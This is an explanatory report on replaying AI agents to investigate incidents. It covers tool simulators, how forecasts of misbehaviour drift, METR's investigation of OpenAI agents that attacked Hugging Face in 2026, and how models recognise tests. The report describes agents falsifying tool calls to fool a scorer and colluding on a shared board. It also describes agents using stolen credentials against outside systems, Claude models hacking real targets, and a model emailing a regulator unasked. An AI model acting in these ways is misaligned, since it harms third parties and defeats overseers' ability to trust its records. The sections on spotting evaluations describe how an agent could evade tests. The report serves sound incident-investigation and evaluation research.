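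Investigators can also stop the replay when the record runs out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a method that serves stored responses and abandons the run if the program raises an error. This prevents false faults but discards runs in which the agent does something new, including those in which it behaves better than it did in the original run. Investigators who calculate the leak rate only from finished runs will therefore overestimate it.

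### Copies and read-only connections

A time-matched copy of the code is the version the agent was working on, including files not yet saved to the shared repository. Commands actually run on this copy, so whatever steps the agent takes, it can edit a file, read it again and find its changes. The payments company can also start copies of its payment service and database inside the sandbox. It should use such copies for as much of the environment as it can, because the responses the agent gets then depend on the state of the machine.

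A read-only connection lets the agent look at a live service without changing it. This works well for content that rarely changes, such as published documentation, but it shows the service as it is today. Reading can also cause harm. The Cornell agent that set off the security alert had only searched and downloaded public pages, and a request to read a web page can carry a password in the URL. Williams and colleagues describe a safer arrangement, in which a tool simulator uses the read-only connection to infer what a request would probably have returned.

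### Tool simulators

A tool simulator is a language model that makes up the results of tool calls. It can respond to any call, including those a recording has no response for, but it can produce a convincing reply much more easily than a correct one.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the full state of a small software environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict both the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the state. The models almost always got the state right when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something, and rarely when it made five or more changes. When calls made three or more changes, four of the models still gave a reply that exactly matched the real one in at least half of the cases where they got the state wrong. An agent reading those replies would have had no sign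 that anything was wrong.

The test was strict in counting any wrong value as a failure, even a timestamp that nobody could predict without running the code, and the models answered without extended reasoning. But a simulator that has to remember a server's state over forty steps has a harder task, because one mistake can lead to others. For example, it might report that a file transfer succeeded and, ten steps later, describe the destination folder without the file in it.

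Simulators can also get faults wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with 50 real interactions, half of them failures, with the workplace app Lark. A basic simulator produced generic error messages where the real server gives specific codes. Tools the researchers wrote as ordinary programs came much closer to the real responses. If the agent's behaviour depends on which fault it meets, as Jha and colleagues' results suggest, a vague error may not trigger the same behaviour as the real one.

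### Realism win rate

Williams and colleagues combined these substitutes in the largest published test of the approach. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, all from the part of the traffic for which they had the complete state of the code. The original model was GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.5 continue from a shared prefix, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated its tools with four aids:

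- The original trajectory. A repeated call can receive its original result, and a similar call something close to it. This also reproduces passing faults, which the researchers consider important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. It helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
- A time-matched copy of the code in a container, where the simulator can run any command that needs no network or other outside state.
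- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's responses usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure the result, they gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge had to pick the real one.

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picked the simulated continuation ÷ all pairs

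A rate of 0% means the judge always recognises the simulation, and 50% means it does no better than guessing. The four aids raised the rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each aid tested on its own helped, and their benefits seemed to add up. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so they had not deliberately made the judge easy to fool.

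This is good evidence that simulated coding sessions can look real. However, the judge compared finished transcripts and could not probe the environment. An agent inside a replay can run a command twice to see whether the results agree, or test an address that should work. In one of Jha and colleagues' runs, an agent that received a false 404 examined its network settings, tried other sites, and worked out that something was blocking one domain. The Codex transcripts contain only the tests that the agent happened to run.

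An average over ordinary work is also a poor guide to rare events. If one session in a thousand involved a production password and the judge spotted the simulation every time, the overall rate would fall only from 50% to 49.95%. The payments company should measure the rate on sessions that resemble its own case.

Other researchers report much lower results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated safety audits, using the model under test as the judge. Its methods raised the rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The paper also recreated 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message, and the best single method still scored below 20% for both models. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, partly because the recreated coding sessions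 started with only one real message, while OpenAI's simulations had a long shared history and the actual code. But this difference suggests that a replay's realism depends heavily on how much of the original the investigators have kept.

A more realistic simulation does not necessarily have higher fidelity. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' original audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach a human. The methods that made the audits more realistic, raising the win rate from 1% to 6%, also made them less blunt. This combination of conditions no longer occurred, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the proper channels instead. Investigators who let a simulator smooth out the odd details of a real incident may therefore remove the detail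 that triggered the agent's actions.

### How much of the forecast error came from the environment

Williams and colleagues also tested how well replays predict the frequency of misbehaviour, using ordinary ChatGPT conversations rather than the Codex sessions. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and used the results to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across this and two earlier releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but a few were much further off.

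The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate for GPT-5.4. Other forecasts were too high. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to conceal uncertainty 339 times per 100,000 turns, and it did so about 247 times.

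They then split the error into two parts. Environment error is the difference between GPT-5.4's real rate and its rate when it continues its own real conversations in the replay system. Prefix error is the difference between continuing its own conversations and continuing those of GPT-5.2. If each part is written as a ratio, the two multiply:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ replay rate from own conversations) × (replay rate from own conversations ÷ forecast)

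With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers therefore attribute most of their largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, mainly to imperfect resampling. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their system for generating responses and the one used in production.

Investigators who replay an accused agent continue its own trajectory with the same model, so they avoid prefix error but not environment error, which can be large. For calculator hacking, if the whole error was a factor of about 21 and prefix error accounted for a factor of at most 2.5, environment error was a factor of at least 8. The same model, continuing its own conversations, therefore showed the behaviour at most about one-eighth as often in the replay system as in real use. An investigator who relied on those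 replays could have concluded that a common behaviour was rare.

This was one behaviour in one system, and the later Codex replays did better. When GPT-5.4 continued its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real traffic. The payments company can make the same comparison because it runs the agent on several hundred servers and has their logs. It can replay a sample of ordinary nights and count how often the agent opens password files, contacts unfamiliar hosts or asks for help. If the agent does these things much less often in the replays than in the logs, the company should repair the sandbox before drawing any conclusion from a replay in which no leak occurs.

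## When the record is incomplete or falsified: the Hugging Face investigation of 2026

The methods described so far assume that investigators can still run the accused model and can trust most of the record. Outside investigators could do neither when they examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The investigators published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

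### What happened

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

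OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. On 8 July, agents started leaving each other messages there. About 1,200 eventually used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce correct flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, and Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

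Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled this as the main motive of about 60 agents, and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive of about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

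The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any check of the transcripts, so the agents could simply have submitted their flags. Their false belief probably helped trigger the attack, and a replay whose instructions explained the scoring correctly would have removed much of the reason for it.

### No access to the main model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI wrote, "Following the incident, we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." The statement gives no reason for the restriction. Restricting a model that has just attacked another company is an understandable precaution, but it also prevents anyone from measuring how readily the model would do it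 again. OpenAI presumably kept a copy, since it encrypted the model, so a replay may still be possible.

A replay is still useful when hundreds of agents have already done the same thing. Their conduct shows that HPIM will attack an outside company under some conditions. But the agents were reading and answering each other's messages, so 700 participants are far from 700 independent samples. The record also cannot show which conditions mattered. With access to the model, investigators could have given it a solvable task, or told it plainly that no one would read its transcript, and counted how often it still joined the attack.

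Most or all of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The investigators had ample access to it, including a version without its usual restrictions, but they used it to read transcripts. Every experiment in the report and its appendices analyses existing records, and none restarts an agent running on either model. Replays of GPT-5.6 Sol look feasible in principle, because the largest batch of transcripts included 122 of its runs. But they would have revealed little about HPIM, and the investigators had only six days. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the kind of question replays are best suited to answer.

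### Missing times and lost steps

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. A replay would need them because the message board changed constantly. In its first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, about 6.6 a minute. At that rate, a five-minute error would give a restored agent about 33 messages too many or too few.

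The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by asking its machine for the date. They assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test did not cover the long stretches without any.

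Errors of this size can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. In one case, an agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the main message board existed. METR now thinks this was a mistake, possibly caused by a wrong timestamp. An investigator who accepted this order might have concluded that the agent acted without any influence from the other agents.

Some steps were missing from the transcripts because the agents' containers occasionally reset. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier point and erased the latest part of its transcript, but left its messages on the board. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending. The same thing could happen in a replay that restored an agent from a snapshot but left the board in its later state.

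METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also ended too early, so the collection contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board during the week. That is enough to establish the general course of events, but it is a weaker basis for accusing a single agent, whose decisive step may be in the missing part.

### Falsified tool calls

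At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified, so those parts do not accurately show what the machine did. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

The investigators could not rule out subtler cases. Their first search for deception had missed this tampering completely, and the later search that found the 96 cases overlooked some others, including one by the agent that founded the board. But METR argues reasonably that large-scale falsification is unlikely, because agents working from the crude tests in the transcripts towards tampering that leaves no trace would probably have left some attempts of intermediate quality.

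A falsified record makes the machine harder to restore than the conversation. The false result belongs in the restored conversation because the model actually read it. If investigators rebuild the machine by rerunning the recorded commands, they may run a command that never ran that day and omit one that did. Comparing outputs might expose the mismatch, but if investigators then discarded every run that failed to match, they would exclude the agents that had tampered with the record.

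The best protection is a record that the agent can't reach. Many agents edited the log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, because a different mechanism produced them. For the payments company, a network log kept on another machine is therefore better evidence than the server's command history, which the accused agent may have been able to edit. An altered history could hide a leak or make an innocent agent look guilty.

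### Why replaying one agent would mislead

If OpenAI had restored a single HPIM agent and given it an impossible task in a sealed sandbox, the agent might well have tried to cheat. But it would probably never have attacked Hugging Face, because it would have had no message board, no credentials found by another agent and no working attack to copy.

The timing supports this. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and a second agent confirmed the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20%. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators studied only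 agents that had used the board, so they had no comparison group. Still, few of these agents could have carried out the attack using only what they had found themselves.

Other agents could also apply pressure. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to gain information for the rest. One of them tried to put off its experiment for two hours, until another agent urged it to keep its promise. If that agent refused when replayed alone, its refusal would be weak evidence of how it acts under pressure from others.

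The board sometimes restrained agents too. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent appeared to drop the idea. If investigators replayed the first agent alone, no other agent would be there to object, and it might send the email. They would then be observing misconduct that had not occurred in the original situation.

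A better replay would include the board. OpenAI saved about 1.2 million entries from it, most of them fragments of files, so investigators could let a restored agent read the old messages. But the agent would get no reply to anything new it wrote. A language model could play the other agents, although its messages might not be realistic. Investigators could instead run the whole group again, but this would be very expensive because many of the original transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It would also recreate a group of agents that had already broken out of their containers.

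Even a complete rerun could go differently. The attack depended on a few lucky discoveries, and a large share of the agents stopped at once, around 01:30 on 12 July. All 11 agents an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which. If the agents kept running in a replay, the attack might go further than it did in July.

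The stolen credentials would no longer work either. Some agents still running on 13 July discovered this. One decided to wait, and another told the board that its Hugging Face token was invalid and that this line of work could not continue. As with the payments company's changed password, a fair replay would need invented credentials and a stand-in for Hugging Face's systems that accepted them.

### Tracing messages to their writers

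The investigators compared the messages that agents had posted on the board with transcripts of the actions that posted them, rather than replaying the agents. If the collection of transcripts was complete, a message picked at random from the board should match an action in one of them.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this collection by tracing a sample of messages, and found the writer of only 3 of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face. A more thorough search by OpenAI found 6. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for the board's name.

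The investigators then drew 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely or certain writer for another six, leaving one unexplained.

The additional transcripts changed the findings as well as the totals. Before the third visit, the investigators did not know that agents were falsifying tool calls, and they were very unsure how well the agents coordinated. Anyone who built a replay from the first 285 transcripts would have trusted tool results that needed checking and known much less about what the agents were telling each other.

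Tracing also helps prevent false accusations. Anyone could post to the board under any name, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. At least 19 agents later began signing messages cryptographically, but they had signed only 429 by the end of 13 July. METR used the larger collection to check the names against the transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent. Without such a check, a message under an agent's name would be weak evidence that the agent wrote it.

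The test starts from messages on the main board. Agents also used other channels, so the test misses any that communicated only there. In addition, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way but cannot rule it out.

### Relying on AI analysts

No team could have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only a small part of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

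The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

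GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, though it made up a small minority of the participants. METR did not notice it lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have caught a lie. Using an analyst model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential transcripts. The investigators believe a capable person with enough time would have made far fewer errors, but the work would have been impossible at this speed without AI. Their figures for motives and other matters of interpretation therefore deserve less trust than the message tracing, where an analyst has to cite a specific action that people can check.

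### Letting outsiders run the models

Before it began work at OpenAI, METR had set out what such an investigation should include. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the most serious ones. METR says outsiders should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They should also have full transcripts or the original environments. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining experiments that leave out parts of the data. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

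The case for running the models is that METR wants to answer questions that transcripts are much less useful for. Transcripts can show what an agent did and how it explained itself, but METR also wants to know whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. Independence matters because the developer has an interest in the answers. OpenAI set the dates in scope for the investigation there and could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

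Anthropic's own incidents show that rerunning the accused models can reveal things the original transcripts alone cannot. During cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic restarted three of the models from various points in their transcripts. One, an unreleased research model, had originally stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on attacking in most of the restarts, so stopping may have been luck rather than good judgement. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

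Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access. The company found them only in August, while gathering material for METR. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic has since engaged METR to investigate all four incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,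 is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

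## How an agent can tell a replay from live work

When investigators run an accused model in a sandbox, the model may recognise the sandbox, which could make the test unfair. Several kinds of cue can distinguish a replay from live work. Researchers have three main ways to measure whether models notice these cues, and the methods often give conflicting results.

### Kinds of cue

The most obvious cue is the format of the task. Tests often come as multiple-choice questions or neat exercises, while real users make typing mistakes and change their minds. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, asked three models whether chats and agent sessions were real, then looked for the features that influenced their answers. Multiple choice was the strongest sign of a test in chats, and requirements that changed partway through made agent sessions look more real.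 This cue is unlikely to give away the payments company's replay, which begins with a real engineer's message.

Implausible content is harder to avoid. In the same report, placeholder names and oversimplified tools made agent sessions look staged. Investigators can introduce such content by accident when they replace secrets and personal data. An obviously fake password, for example, gives the agent a reason to doubt the rest of the session.

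An environment can also be inconsistent even if each part looks convincing. When a tool simulator's reply contradicts one from ten steps earlier, each may still be plausible alone, so investigators who check replies one at a time will miss the contradiction.

Another weakness of prefix replays is the break between the restored history and the sandbox, which resumes the run at a later date. The clock may jump, or a tool may phrase its error messages differently than it did ten steps earlier. A rerun from the original task avoids this because it has no earlier record for the sandbox to contradict.

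A change of model can cause a similar break. If the original model is unavailable and investigators substitute a related one, the substitute's context will contain 39 steps written by another model. *EvalDetectBench* suggests that this matters somewhat. In the study, six models judged real working sessions produced by each of the six. Which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variation in how much it looked like a test. When each judge first rewrote up to the last nine messages of a session, the original writer still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation.

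These figures measure how much a session looks like a test, so they don't establish whether a reader notices a change of writer. The judges also rated sessions from their own model family as only slightly more real than sessions from other families. The mismatch is therefore probably a modest cue, and investigators can avoid it by running the original model.

The last kind of cue is the oddness of the situation. An exposed password, an urgent order and nobody to ask may look like a safety test because many safety tests contain these things. But real incidents are odd too, and the payments agent may have suspected a test on the night of the alarm. If it voiced that suspicion in its recorded reasoning, a replay that prompts it to do so again is reproducing the original situation correctly.

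### Noticing and checking

An agent can notice any of these cues in passing, or it can deliberately test whether its situation is real. Security researchers call such a test a "red pill" when malware (software written to do harm) performs it, and a countermeasure that hides the analysis machine a "blue pill". *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents and warns that every tool an agent has for its work also lets it examine its surroundings.

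OpenAI's agents went as far as attacking Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But they already knew they were in a test and wanted to know what it measured.

Investigators can look for passive cues by reading a replay before relying on it. Active checks are harder to prepare for because an agent may examine a part of the sandbox that nobody thought to make convincing. But they are easier to spot afterwards, because a check appears in the trajectory as a tool call and an agent can notice a passive cue without leaving any trace.

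Aonzo and colleagues recommend treating attempts to examine the environment as a sign of risk. Such attempts are a reasonable basis for choosing which sessions to review, but they are weak evidence of guilt. An agent repairing a payment service has good reasons to check the clock, the network and the running processes. Before the company draws conclusions from such commands, it should count how often the agent runs them on ordinary nights.

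None of the studies discussed below measures whether a model actively checks its surroundings. In most of them, the model only reads a prompt or a finished transcript. In some of OpenAI's tests, the model had working tools, but the researchers did not measure whether it used them to check. The results may therefore understate what an agent could discover by investigating.

### Three ways to measure awareness

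The simplest way to measure an agent's suspicion is to have a monitor, usually another language model, flag any remark in the agent's reasoning that the situation may be a test. This detects suspicion as it arises, without prompting the agent to think about tests.

But a model can recognise a test and not mention it, so *EvalDetectBench* treats stated awareness as a lower bound. It cites Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of some test runs. Models that do not reason in writing mentioned them less than 1% of the time. Training can also change the rate of stated awareness. Anthropic reported that it rose from 20% to 80% while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was being trained. It is hard to know how much of such a rise comes from better recognition and how much from the model writing down its suspicion more often.

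Researchers can instead give a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* treats the result as an upper bound on how well the model detects tests unprompted, because a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither *EvalDetectBench* nor earlier work has tested. The question may also make the model more suspicious.

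The wording of the question greatly affects whether a model classes a transcript as a test. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when the researchers asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers make sense, since a benchmark can consist of realistic work.

A reader of *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* reported a similar problem after trying two of its questions on Anthropic's internal coding traffic. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked three times whether each of 100 sampled prompts came from a user or a test, and it answered "user" every time for 94 of them. The other six looked as though they might really be tests. A question that told the model to act as an auditor looking for fake conversations produced far more false alarms.

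The same reader gave the model each conversation as a document instead of adding the question as a further turn. A model that has just done something harmful might otherwise claim that the situation was fake, even if it believed at the time that it was real. The payments company should take the same precaution. If it asks the accused agent "Did you think this was a test?", the agent may make up an excuse.

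The remaining measure is a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. If *a*(*x*) is the list of activations at the last word of prompt *x*, then

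*v* = average over the pairs of [*a*(real-user prompt) − *a*(evaluator prompt)]

score of a new prompt *x* = *a*(*x*) · *v*, with *v* scaled to length 1

A high score means that the activations resemble those for a real user, and a low score that they resemble those for an evaluator.

A probe does not depend on what the model writes. However, the signal it finds may not affect what the model does, and the probe may be detecting another difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their format. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a company that rents a hosted model usually lacks.

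### OpenAI's comparison

Williams and colleagues used the first two kinds of measure to compare real conversations, their simulated deployment and a range of traditional tests. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each was real. Monitors searched the reasoning for statements that the model was in an evaluation. They also searched for metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader will judge an answer.

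| Transcripts | Detector classed as a test | Model stated that it was in an evaluation | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

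The detector rated the simulated conversations no more suspicious than the real ones. When it wrongly classed a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Stated awareness of being tested was rare in both sets. It appeared in roughly 54 conversations in one and 21 in the other, out of about 300,000 each, so the absolute difference is small even though the ratio is about 2.6 to 1.

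The traditional tests show how much we can miss if we rely on a model to say that it is being tested. Most such statements in the scheming tests came from one of the 15 sets of tasks. In eight sets, GPT-5.2 never said it was in an evaluation, yet the detector classed more than 99% of the transcripts as tests. The transcripts therefore contained enough information to identify them as tests, though this does not prove that GPT-5.2 recognised the tests while working on them, since only the detector was asked directly. If a model's reasoning does not mention being tested, that is poor evidence that the model took the test for real work.

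Real prefixes help because they remove the most obvious cues. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a solution in a file with a standard name. Conversations with real users rarely have these features, and their content is plausible because nobody invented it. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations, so the writing style did not change. The payments company's replay would have the same advantages at step 40, because the 39 steps before it would be real.

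### Why this does not settle the case of an agent

The simulated ChatGPT conversations each contained one new response, and the rest of the text was real. An agent that continues from step 40 may take dozens more steps, and the sandbox supplies the result of every one. If each result had an independent 2% chance of revealing the simulation, the chance that at least one of 40 results would reveal it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a simulator that loses track of a file will probably make related mistakes later. But a long replay still gives an agent more opportunities to notice the simulation than a single response does.

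The sample also consisted of ordinary ChatGPT use, without Codex sessions or conversations with attached files. An accused agent is typically in an unusual situation, which may make it suspicious even if the reconstruction is perfect.

Williams and colleagues reached a realism win rate of 49.5% in their Codex simulations, but that does not settle whether a working agent can recognize a replay either. Unlike their judge, the agent has no real transcript for comparison, which makes a replay harder to recognize, but it can test its environment, which makes the task easier.

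The payments company could run its own detector on its replays and its real logs. If the detector classes 5% of ordinary nights and 60% of replays as tests, the difference may come from the sandbox or from the oddness of the incident. To find out which, the company should also run the detector on logs from other real emergencies. If it classes those as tests about as often as it does the replays, the sandbox is probably not the problem.

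### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* covers more models than OpenAI's study and draws its transcripts from more varied sources. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from tests and 333 from real use. About a third involve agents, and the rest are chats. Twelve models acted as judges, each answering up to five questions about every transcript. The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the questions separately for each judge, because a question that works well for one model may hardly work for another.

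A transcript's score is the share of questions the judge answered "test". The researchers measure each judge by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The judges ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families.

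This is well above chance but much weaker than OpenAI's result. A detector that flags about 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations has an AUROC of roughly 0.97. Differences in the material may explain much of the gap. OpenAI compared everyday ChatGPT conversations with formal tests, and the two differ in subject and format. *EvalDetectBench* includes many real coding sessions, which have more in common with coding tests. A payments agent's work also looks technical whether it is live or replayed, so OpenAI's near-perfect detection of traditional tests probably exaggerates how easily a model would recognise a good replay.

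Weaker models do worse. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 openly available models to classify 500 chat transcripts. The models had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is the usual measure of its size. Only 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

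Model size made surprisingly little difference. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by about 0.07. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason at length before answering made no reliable difference.

### Format or understanding

A model that recognises a test may have understood its purpose or merely noticed that it looks like an exam. To find out which, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Both groups included prompts written like benchmark questions and prompts written casually, so a model could not reliably identify the tests from format alone.

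The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well on the chat transcripts dropped to about chance. Gemma2-9B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Some of these models correctly identified more than 90% of the test prompts that looked like benchmark questions but almost none of the real-use prompts that looked the same, apparently because they had learned to recognise exam questions.

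Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal activations, using one set of prompts, and tested it on reworded versions of others. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, although the rewording cut Gemma2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answer but not its internal distinction between tests and real use. This is plausible, but rewording keeps the subject of a prompt, and the probe may have learned to recognise subjects. The researchers cite a study by Devbunova which found that standard probes mostly track format.

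*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also found a gap between activations and words in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. The researchers tested their probes on real chats and on questions from MASK, an honesty test. In every model, the probe at the best layer (a stage in the model's processing) reached an AUROC above 0.7. Choosing the best of many layers inflates this result, and at some layers the probes did worse than chance. But probes with random directions did not separate the two kinds of prompt in the same way.

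The models' responses rarely mentioned the test awareness that the probes detected. The researchers collected 3,000 responses to MASK questions from each model, and an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Prompts that scored higher on the probe were hardly more likely to produce a mention of being tested, with correlations of at most 0.19. For most of the models, a probe using a random direction predicted these mentions about as well.

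The probe's direction can still influence what a model writes, although its natural strength on a given prompt poorly predicts whether the model will mention evaluation. When the researchers pushed the activations of four of the models towards the evaluator side during generation, the models mentioned evaluation more often, and their average awareness scores rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

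Nayan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared six measures across their models. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. The models that classified chat transcripts best were no better at the format-controlled task and did not have stronger internal signals. An investigator who reports that an agent "showed no evaluation awareness" should therefore state which measure produced that result.

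### Do larger models use better cues?

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. An AI judge then sorted the explanations by whether the model pointed to the prompt's format, pointed to other surface details that looked artificial, recalled a known benchmark, or reasoned about why somebody would ask such a question.

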